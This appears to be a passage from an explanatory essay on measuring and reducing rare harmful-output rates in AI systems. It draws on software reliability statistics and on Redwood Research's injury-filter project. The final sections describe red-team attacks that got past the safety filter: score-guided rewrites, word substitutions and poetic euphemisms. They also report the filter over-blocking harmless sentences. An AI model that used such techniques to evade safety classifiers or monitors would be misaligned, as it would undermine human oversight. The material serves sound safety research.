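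*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives both kinds of curve from the same sum. Its learner memorises every example and errs only on items it has not seen. If all items are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the i-th most common item has frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the error falls as a power law, in proportion to t^(−α/(1+α)). The table uses α = 1, which gives 1/√t. With α = 1/2 the tail is heavier, and a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as many examples.

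Hutter also found that when the rates of failure modes shrink exponentially along an infinite list, the error still falls only as 1/t. If the list is finite, the decline eventually becomes exponential, but only after reviewers have had time to encounter the rarest modes.

Conventional software seems to fall towards the favourable end of this range. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) cites a NASA study in which each fault's failure rate was a fixed fraction of the previous fault's. That pattern puts the same number of faults in each tenfold range of rates, so the overall failure rate falls as 1/t. A language model's tail could be heavier or lighter.

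### What fuzzing campaigns found

The best evidence on rare failures comes from fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs until something breaks. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of computing time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same known bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by compressing the timestamps of real runs and assumed that coordination added no overhead, so the number of machines needed in practice would be higher.

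The proposed explanation is the failure-mode model. As testing grows, the chance of having found any particular bug stays near zero for a long time, then rises to nearly one around the amount of testing at which the bug is expected to appear. If the bugs' rates are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, each doubling of testing finds about the same number of new bugs. This pattern fails if all bugs are equally common or only one is left.

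The exponential growth in effort per bug matters less for the failure rate, because later bugs are rarer and users seldom meet them. With rates spread this evenly, ten times the effort finds a fixed number of extra bugs but cuts the residual rate tenfold. Attackers who search at random face the same exponential growth. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical case, a company uses a hundred times as many machines as before, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need a hundred times as many machines as the company to find about five more.

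Large records of repeated testing show fast early gains followed by a plateau. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 1.12 million sessions on 878 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software, usually daily. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share dropped below 5% by the 26th session, then settled around 2.19% for the next two thousand sessions.

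These programs kept changing, and a fixed program with a finite list of bugs would not show this plateau. Shirai and colleagues cite earlier work that traced 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent code changes. In their own data, the share of code that the tests reached had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of those that did not. A developer who keeps updating a generator may see a similar plateau, however many old failures the loop removes.

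### The price of one more failure

If a developer reviews random outputs and a fraction r of them are still harmful, finding one harmful output takes 1/r labels on average. That is 100 labels at a rate of 1% and 100,000 labels at a rate of one in 100,000. If each label cost 20 cents, the cost of finding one harmful output would rise from $20 to $20,000.

Later fixes also lower the residual rate by less. In the long-tailed system above, finding the next new failure takes about 1,450 labels after 10,000 reviews and 14,500 after a million. The failure mode found after a million reviews is on average a hundred times rarer than the one found after 10,000, so removing it lowers the residual rate by only a hundredth as much. Each unit of improvement therefore takes a thousand times as many labels.

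A model can label outputs far faster than people can, but as failures become rare, false alarms make up more of what it flags. Suppose a model judge flags every harmful output and 0.1% of the harmless ones, and people check whatever it flags. When the harmful rate r is 1%, people check about 1.1 outputs for each real failure. When r is one in 100,000, they check about 101. That is still about a thousandth of the labour of reviewing everything, but the labour per failure again rises in proportion to 1/r.

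Without the human check, about 100 of every 101 examples added to the filter's training data as harmful would be harmless, which could teach the filter to over-refuse. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, call this the contamination trap. They modelled a loop that searches for new discoveries by generating candidates, checking them and retraining on those it accepts. As the easy discoveries run out, the checker must wrongly accept fewer and fewer candidates, or the errors will outnumber the real finds. They also proved that with a long tail like the one in the table, the number of outputs needed to find D distinct items is proportional to D², so doubling the number of known failure modes would take about four times as many outputs.

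### Searching where failures are likely

A developer can find failures with fewer labels by reviewing outputs that are more likely than average to be harmful. If the selection method makes failures k times as common among the reviewed outputs, finding each one takes 1/(k·r) labels. In the OpenAI measurements described earlier, k was more than 300 for harassment on hard prompts, so finding one failure would take about five labels, compared with about 1,600 in ordinary traffic.

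The same measurements show that selecting which prompts to label can miss some harms entirely. A developer who labelled only the hard prompts would have found no extremist content, while random review would find about one case per 22,000 labels.

Let μᵢ be the rate of mode i among the selected outputs. The mode survives t reviews with probability e^(−μᵢt), and if it survives, it still adds λᵢ to the residual rate in ordinary traffic. Its largest possible contribution is therefore λᵢ/μᵢ times the old bound of 1/(e·t). If the search makes a mode a hundred times as common, the bound on that mode falls a hundredfold. Reviewing the selected outputs will never remove a mode that the search doesn't reach. If the residual rate is 0.01% and half of it comes from such modes, the rate will never fall below 0.005%.

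Bishop analyzed a similar mismatch in ordinary software. His example program has a common section and two branches of equal length, and testers send 99% of the tests down one branch. If users then use both branches equally, the bound on the failure rate becomes 17 times as high. A change in what users ask for could likewise raise the bound for a language model that its developer tested thoroughly on last year's requests.

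Active learning usually selects the outputs about which the current filter is least certain. This works well near the filter's threshold, where one label can settle many similar cases. In a blind spot, however, the filter is often confident and wrong. If it gives recipes with brand names a score of 0.01, a search near 0.5 will miss them. The developer can reserve some labels for random outputs, but finding each harmful output that way still takes about 1/r labels on average.

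Software testers have measured how quickly the rate of new finds falls for different search methods. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) described the number of new vulnerabilities found per week after t weeks of searching as proportional to t^(−a). From earlier experiments, they took a to be between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for crowds of people paid for each vulnerability they report. They estimated an initial rate of about 86 a week for a fuzzer and 6 for a crowd. If a is 3 for the fuzzer, then by week 10 it finds about one vulnerability every twelve weeks, while the crowd still finds more than two a week.

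When a is above 1, the total number of finds approaches a limit however long the search runs. A developer who stops seeing failures may therefore have found nearly everything the search method can find, while many failures remain. The crowd's advantage probably comes in part from the variety of people in it. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* similarly suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year.

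Better targeting can also modestly reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Raise or Check?*, Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict on which days programmers had introduced a vulnerability into a project, then simulated extra fuzzing on the riskiest days. The best strategy used 91.6 extra sessions per vulnerability found, against 171.9 for a rule that ignored the predictions. Nearly halving the number of extra sessions is useful, but it doesn't change how fast the amount of testing needed grows.

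### Estimating the share that nobody has seen

Failures that have appeared only once give a clue to how many have not appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns that clue into a number:

unseen share ≈ number of modes seen exactly once / number of outputs sampled

To see why, suppose we draw n + 1 outputs and set one aside at random. It belongs to a mode missing from the other n only if that mode occurs exactly once in the whole set. The chance of this is the number of modes seen once divided by n + 1. *Forking* (2026) shows that the expected unseen share after n draws is exactly the expected number of modes seen once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1.

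A million outputs drawn from the long-tailed system before any repairs would contain about 138 failure modes, about 69 of which would appear only once. The estimate is therefore 69 in a million, or 0.0069%. This matches the residual rate in the table because the modes missing from the sample are the ones that would survive the repairs.

The developer must count the modes before repairing any of them. If the developer removes each mode as soon as it appears, no mode can appear twice, and the number seen once no longer provides any information about the rest. Retraining the generator also changes the distribution, so the developer has to start the count again. For similar reasons, Avestimehr and colleagues treat Good–Turing as a measure of the current batch and warn against using it to judge what the loop has yet to discover.

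The estimate has only a loose guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a theorem that, with probability 1 − γ, the estimate's error for n outputs is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n). For a million outputs and 95% confidence, the bound is about half a percentage point, more than 70 times the estimate in the example. It is this large because it must hold for every possible distribution. The typical error in the example would be only about 15% of the estimate, but a developer could not know that without some knowledge of the distribution's tail.

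*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods into software testing from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. One such survey took 102 ecologists a combined 66 years of work and found 6,144 species of insects and other arthropods in less than half a hectare of rainforest. In Böhme's analogy, each test input is an animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species. Tests totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs supported the idea that rare behaviours already seen are a good guide to those still unseen.

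The analogy also helps when no failure has appeared. Böhme (2018) pointed out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that an undiscovered failure counts as an undiscovered species. The estimated chance of meeting any new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure. If a million outputs were all harmless and 50 kinds of answer each appeared exactly once among them, the estimated bound would be 50 in a million. This bound covers only failures that the judge can recognise.

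Extrapolating further is riskier. Böhme's formulas estimate the number of unseen species from the numbers seen once and twice, then project how the unseen share will shrink. In the long-tailed example, with 69 modes seen once and 17 seen twice, they predict that doubling the sample to two million outputs would leave 0.0042% unseen, compared with a true figure of 0.0049%. For ten million outputs they predict 0.00008%, but the true figure is 0.0022%, more than 25 times as high. The projection treats all the unseen modes as equally common, so it misses the slow decline that a long tail causes.

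The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into modes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the same reasoning to data from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting one set of recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and a larger share of the data fell into categories with few examples. With even finer distinctions, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples. Similarly, a developer who counts every brand of bleach as a separate failure mode will get a higher estimate than one who groups all brands together.

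Adaptive search also makes the remaining risk harder to estimate, because a tool that concentrates on promising inputs no longer draws from a fixed distribution. The estimates in *STADS* were still reasonably accurate, but Shirai and colleagues cite later work in which Böhme and others found that existing methods significantly underestimate this risk.

### How retraining differs from fixing a program

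A filter can generalise from a few examples to many failures, whereas a programmer usually fixes one fault at a time. If labels about bleach also teach the filter to catch other dangerous mixtures, seemingly separate modes disappear together. Removing modes in groups of ten would cut the effective N tenfold, and the worst-case bound with it. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's memorising learner with networks that infer the hidden rules behind their data. On such data, the networks' error follows an S-shaped curve, dropping steeply once there are enough examples to infer the rules. A filter that learned a general rule about toxic gases could improve just as abruptly.

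Retraining can also leave a mode partly in place. Bishop and Bloomfield considered faults that programmers can identify only after d failures, and found that the bound becomes N·d/(e·t). If a filter needs ten examples of each mode, the earlier example would need 3.7 billion reviews instead of 370 million.

Progress is slower when each repair weakens a failure mode without eliminating it. Suppose retraining halves a mode's rate each time a judge sees it. The average gap between its appearances then grows by exactly one output for every output reviewed. A mode that began at one in 1,000 would be at roughly one in a million after a million reviews, whereas a complete repair would almost certainly have eliminated it within the first 10,000. Even in a system with a single failure mode, the failure rate would then fall only as 1/t, where t is the number of outputs reviewed.

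The model also assumes that removing one mode leaves the rates of the others unchanged. That is plausible for a filter that blocks a few more outputs, but less so for a retrained generator, which has to replace the answers it no longer gives with others. Retraining can also introduce new failures. Bishop and Bloomfield argued that a few faulty corrections matter little in the long run, because continued testing removes the new faults too. But if every round adds more, the residual rate levels off when retraining creates harm as fast as the loop removes it.

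## How many clean samples it takes to show a low rate

The failure rate at which the loop levels off depends on which failure modes remain and what each repair adds, and a developer usually knows neither. The developer can instead measure the rate directly by drawing new outputs from the finished system and having a judge check them. If the system is good, the judge will find few or no failures, and the developer then has to work out how high the true rate could still be.

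### When the judge finds nothing

Let r be the true residual rate, and suppose for now that the judge makes no mistakes. One output is harmless with probability 1 − r, so n independent outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean sample would appear only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n clean outputs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean outputs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

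Small tests show very little by this standard. In the experiments in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 responses from a model typically contained no failures, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 667. Some methods, including the one in that paper, can estimate lower rates by making failures artificially common, but they need further assumptions.

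The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, n samples would all be clean at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

### When a few failures appear

If the judge finds k failures, the upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

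P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(k failures) = 0.05

Each term comes from the binomial distribution. For example, P(1 failure) is n·r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting k = 0 gives the equation behind the rule of three. Statisticians call the result an exact or Clopper–Pearson limit, because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation to it.

| Failures found | Upper limit on the rate | Outputs needed to show one in a million |
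|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Three failures in three million outputs give an estimate of one in a million, with an interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 in a million. The simpler textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is inaccurate for rare events. With no failures, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain to be zero.

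A system must be much better than the target to pass reliably. If the target is one in a million and the true rate is one in two million, a sample of three million outputs will be clean only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) discusses the case where the true rate is half the target, and limits both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. By the exact method, giving such a system an 80% chance of passing takes about 19 million outputs, with up to 12 failures allowed.

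### Testing again after each round

These calculations assume that the developer tests one fixed system, once, on outputs that were not used to build it. A developer who tests after every round can easily break all three conditions.

Suppose the developer tests three million new outputs after each round and stops at the first clean sample. If retraining leaves the rate at one in a million, each test still has a 5% chance of finding no harmful outputs. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one clean sample is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, the developer could run each of the ten tests at 99.5% confidence, which takes 5.3 million outputs per test.

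Extending a disappointing test has a similar effect. A developer who finds one failure in three million outputs might extend the test to 4.7 million, and then to 6.3 million after a second failure, hoping to meet the next line of the table. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the chance of passing at one of these three points is about 9%. A developer who kept extending the test indefinitely would eventually pass the system. Fixing the sample size and the permitted number of failures in advance avoids the problem.

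Reusing the test outputs can be far more misleading. In the long-tailed system described earlier, the developer removes each failure mode the first time it appears. After a million reviews, running the repaired filter on the same million outputs would show no failures, because the developer has already fixed every failure found in them. The rule of three would then put the rate below three in a million, when the true rate is 69 in a million. Using the same test set to choose between several versions of a filter causes a milder form of this error, even if the developer never trains on that set.

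Adding up clean samples from successive versions may hide a higher failure rate in the latest one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad repair can raise the failure rate without limit, and that only a long clean run after the repair can rule this out. A record of steady improvement does not rule it out either. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted improvement trends to 51 months of data from Waymo's self-driving cars. They warned that the latest change could break the trend, and that a model of the trend would not show this until the next failure.

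In 1997, Littlewood and Wright described a stricter rule than restarting the count from zero after a repair. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, illustrate it with a program that must show a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests correctly. An assessor who initially considers all failure rates equally likely needs to see 4,602 requests without a failure. If the program fails once during the test and programmers fix the fault, an assessor following the stricter rule still counts the failure, assumes the fix changed nothing, and requires 9,229 requests in total. Because the failure happened within the first 4,602 requests, this always means more further testing than a restart would.

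Evidence from before a change can still partly count if the assessor has reason to think the change did no harm. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 clean summer ones, and additional winter driving helped less and less. A retrained filter is a harder case, because the car's software stays the same in their example and they leave software updates for future work.

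### Samples that do not match the traffic

Three million outputs are weaker evidence of a low rate if they come from a small number of prompts, because outputs from the same prompt are not independent samples. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always produces harm and the others never do. The developer picks 3,000 prompts at random and draws 1,000 outputs for each. There is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 prompts is bad and all three million outputs are clean. Applying the rule of three to those outputs would put the rate below one in a million, a hundred times lower than the true rate. The developer should count prompts instead of outputs, which gives an upper limit of one in 1,000.

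The prompts must also resemble those the system will receive. Software engineers describe expected use with an operational profile, which gives the share of each kind of request. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by estimating a failure rate for each kind of task and weighting it by that task's share of use.

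A change in traffic can weaken a good result, because each type of request is weighted by its share of the total. If cleaning questions make up 2% of requests and 3,000 tests of them were clean, their own failure rate is below 0.1%, so they add at most 0.002% to the overall rate. If their share rises to 20%, that limit rises to 0.02%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that every task starts in a fresh session, so their method does not cover long conversations or agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

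A random sample does not bound attackers' success rate, because attackers do not choose requests at random. The two systems compared earlier both average one harmful output in two million, but only one has a bad prompt for an attacker to find. If the developer draws one output for each of three million random prompts, either system has a 22% chance of producing no harmful outputs, so a clean result does not show which system the developer has.

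### When the judge makes mistakes

False alarms can hide a low rate. The model judge described earlier flags every harmful output and 0.1% of the harmless ones. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, about 99% of the judge's flags are false. It flags 0.101% of all outputs in that case, compared with 0.100% if none were harmful.

Missed failures weaken the bound in a different way. A judge that catches only a share s of the harmful outputs finds failures at a rate of s·r. A clean sample then shows only that s·r is below 3/n, so the limit on r itself is

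3/(s·n)

With a judge that catches half of all failures, showing a rate of one in a million takes six million clean outputs. The developer must also know s for the failures that remain. Estimates of s usually come from harmful outputs that people have already recognised, which are probably easier to catch than the rest. For harm in the judge's blind spot, s is zero, and no number of clean outputs can put an upper limit on its rate. In Böhme's example from software testing, a test input can give an intruder extra privileges on a computer without the testing tool detecting anything unusual.

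Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They often use a correction named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. If f is the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags, the judge flags a share q = s·r + f·(1 − r) of all outputs. Solving for r gives

r = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose that s is 90%, f is 0.1% and r is one in 100,000. In a million outputs, the judge will flag an average of about 1,009, of which 1,000 are false alarms. Subtracting the expected false alarms leaves nine real detections, which give the right rate. But the number of flags varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32, which is much larger than nine. About 39% of the time, the formula gives a negative rate. To separate the true rate from zero by three standard deviations, the developer would need about 110 million outputs.

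A larger sample does not correct an error in the developer's value for f. If the true value is 0.101% and the developer uses 0.100%, the formula adds about 1.1 in 100,000 to the estimate, which more than doubles it. Measuring f to within 1% of its value takes about 10 million outputs known to be harmless, and the developer needs a better judge to identify them. The value of f can also change whenever retraining alters how the generator writes.

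Audits of model judges are usually far too small to show a low error rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a manual check of 100 randomly chosen outputs that a judge had labelled. Even if all 100 labels were right, the judge's error rate could be as high as 3%. The paper also notes that its failure rates are particularly sensitive to how the judge separates safe answers from ones that should have been refusals.

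A developer can do better by having people check every flag. In three million outputs, a judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1% raises about 3,000 flags, which a small team could read. If the team is reliable and finds no real harm, the limit is again 3/(s·n), and f no longer matters. The limit still depends on s because nobody reads the outputs the judge didn't flag.

The developer's records must also distinguish between kinds of error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs from a car's safety monitor that record each error but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their analysis assumes that the labels are correct.

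### Why testing alone cannot certify the lowest rates

Engineers met these limits long before language models, in aircraft and nuclear plants. Civil aviation rules asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. They showed that the observer should give it a probability of

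t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it has already run. To expect a billion hours with even odds, the observer must first watch a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

The same formula applies to outputs instead of hours. After three million clean outputs, an observer with no prior opinion should give a 50% chance that the next three million will also be clean, and a 0.3% chance that the next billion will be. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could know a new system was extremely reliable until it had seen a great deal of use. They did not deny that such software exists, and mentioned American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year.

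In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long laboratory tests would take. A flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one such system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 in parallel would take 114 years.

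Butler and Finelli also asked whether repairing faults along the way would shorten the testing. In an earlier experiment with six programs, the failure rate fell quickly as programmers removed bugs. In one program, it dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli assumed that each further repair would keep cutting the rate about fourfold. But that program would still need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

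Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A system that handles one input a month, but can be tested on ten a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Language models partly fit this exception, since a developer can run many copies at once to generate millions of outputs quickly. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. At 20 cents a label, three million labels cost $600,000, and showing a rate of one in a billion would cost $600 million.

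The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. Redesigning the cars during that time could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

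Regulators have responded in part by not relying on such numbers. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

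### Adding evidence about how the system was built

A developer may have good reason to trust a system before testing it, and Bayes' theorem can combine that trust with the test results. But the theorem requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits them and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

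Suppose the developer designed the system to have a failure rate of at most ε, and is confident to a degree θ that it does. The developer wants to claim a somewhat higher rate, p. Zhao and colleagues proved that the most pessimistic prior puts all its weight on just two rates. When no failures appear, one is ε, with probability θ, and the other is just above p, because a system that barely misses the claim is the hardest to expose. After n clean outputs, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

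θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε). The table applies this formula to a developer who aimed for a rate of one harmful output in ten million and wants to claim a rate of one in a million.

| Confidence in the design before testing | Clean outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
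| 95% | none |

For the driving problem, Zhao and colleagues assumed a design goal of cars a hundred times as safe as human drivers. The 275 million miles fell to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars met that goal, and rose to 476 million with 10% confidence.

The last row of the table shows how much the answer can depend on the prior. A developer who is already 95% sure of meeting a stricter goal needs no test to be 95% sure of meeting a looser one. But no number of clean outputs will support a claim below ε, because the developer has stated no belief about lower rates. A failure also increases the amount of testing needed. To show a death rate of about four per billion miles after one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion for an observer who starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

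Ordinary Bayesian calculations need fewer clean samples partly because they rely on details of the prior that nobody has justified. Salako and Muhammad started with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, then kept only the probability it gave to each of three broad ranges of rates. This raised the number of clean requests needed for the same claim from 4,602 to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges.

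Safety engineers have started to use the method in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make testing self-driving cars feasible if confidence in the cars is already fairly high. The assessor has to defend that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues based theirs on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A learned filter that checks a learned generator has no comparable part that engineers can verify this way.

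A developer might instead cite a good record with earlier models to justify a much shorter test. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Applying this to a new model assumes that it resembles the previous ten in every way that matters. It also assumes that the developer knows all ten met the target. For a target of one in a million, finding that out by testing would have taken at least three million clean outputs for each model.

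## The experiment that tried to eliminate injuries from stories

The controlled experiment closest to the complete loop is Redwood Research's story project, which began in August 2021 and produced its main results in 2022. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris described the aim as a system that never added an injury to a story and whose sentences people still preferred to unfiltered ones about half the time. The project combined a generator, a filter, human judges and three kinds of attack, with retraining after each. Both models were tiny by 2026 standards, but the project is still worth studying closely because the team published its counts, thresholds and costs, as well as the stories its filter misjudged.

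### The task, the models and the judges

Each prompt consisted of three sentences of fiction, and the generator wrote a fourth. The team started from GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and trained it further on fan fiction. By mistake, they used only the alphabetically first files of a huge archive, so most of the training stories were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. The blogger Scott Alexander put their number at about 4,300 in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the team didn't correct the mistake because all its labels so far were for this generator's sentences. He agreed that tests on those sentences might cover only a narrow range of injuries.

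The filter was DeBERTa V3, a model with 304 million parameters, about a ninth of the generator's size. It took the prompt and the new sentence as input and estimated the probability that a person would say the sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system generated another sentence, and after 100 rejections it returned nothing.

More than 100 people labelled sentences, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. To count, an injury had to be introduced in the new sentence, or the new sentence had to show that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt suggested. An eight-page guide covered odd cases, such as counting injuries to vampires but not to zombies.

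Random fan fiction contains few injuries, so the team wrote simple rules to find promising passages for the first training set. One rule selected passages that contained the word "sliced" and mentioned a weapon but no food. The generator then wrote new final sentences for these passages, and the judges labelled them.

### A large reduction before the first attack

To measure performance on ordinary traffic, the team drew 100,033 new sentences from the generator. The judges found injuries in 2,447 of them, or 2.4%. The baseline filter, which had not yet been trained on any adversarial examples, missed two of the 2,447. With this filter and resampling, an estimated 0.003% of sentences would still contain injuries, a rate about 800 times lower than without a filter.

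Ziegler and colleagues credited much of this reliability to very strict thresholds. The baseline system blocked any sentence that the filter gave more than a 0.17% chance of describing an injury, and later versions used thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%. At these thresholds, the filters also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

People who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences for the same prompt had almost no preference between them. They chose the unfiltered one about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The comparison was reasonably fair to the unfiltered generator, because the filtered system was counted as losing on any prompt where no sentence passed the filter.

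A strict threshold does little harm to the quality of the stories because a story can continue in many ways. If the filter blocks a good sentence, the next draft is often just as good. Filan suggested that a strict threshold would do more harm in a task such as Go, where few moves win, and Ziegler agreed. The measured loss of quality also depends on the prompts. Shlegeris had pointed out that most fan fiction does not consist of fight scenes, so a quality test on random prompts mostly measures cases in which avoiding injury is easy.

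The system also failed completely on some prompts, which the average doesn't show. Some versions of the filter rejected every continuation of an explanation of eye colour, a description of someone fishing or a recipe for a magic potion. In other cases the system avoided injury by abandoning the story. Alexander tried a prompt about a plane carrying a nuclear bomb, with a looser threshold of 0.8%. The only sentence to pass was the beginning of an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time.

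### Three kinds of attack

In the first adversarial round, contractors wrote prompts and final sentences by hand, trying to describe an injury that the filter would miss. They could see the filter's score as they typed, so they knew whether an edit was helping. The team then retrained the filter on the examples the contractors found.

For the second round, the team had GPT-3, a larger language model, rewrite existing examples with different names and details. People then checked the rewrites that the filter had passed. Checking a sentence for injuries is much faster than inventing an injury that gets past the filter, so the same amount of human time yielded more training data.

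In the third round, contractors started from a passage that already contained an injury and edited it until the score dropped below 5%. An editing tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Contractors had to choose replacements that kept the injury. This round produced about 4,900 labels.

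Ziegler and colleagues recorded one such attack on the filter from the first round. In the original passage, a man who had expected to search "over a hundred bodies" spots a possible survivor. The filter gave this passage a score of 67%. After 23 minutes and many substitutions, the score had fallen to 0.2%, but the bodies were now "mummified" and "rotting", and the rest of the passage was barely coherent.

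Surge AI, the data-labelling company that recruited the attackers, looked for people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. Euphemisms and double negatives did not fool the filter. Attackers got past it by writing that a character must press a button to avoid being crushed, and then that time ran out. They also got past it by describing injuries poetically, such as writing "wine-colored wetness" instead of blood.

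The team also tried to automate the search. It trained two filters on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing passages on which they disagreed. Often they disagreed because one filter had raised a false alarm, not because the other had missed an injury, and the model's passages became repetitive. People still had to check the results because the team had no automatic way to tell whether a passage contained an injury. Having people label passages on which several filters disagreed worked somewhat better, but Ziegler told Filan that the improvement was too small to include in the paper.

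### How much harder the filter became to fool

The team then measured the average time per successful attack, dividing the total time spent attacking each version of the filter by the number of successes. Over two weeks, contractors attacked all four versions, switching each day in an order that varied from person to person. With the editing tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the baseline to 26 minutes for the final version. In a smaller experiment without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. That is an increase by a factor of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5, so the gain was probably real.

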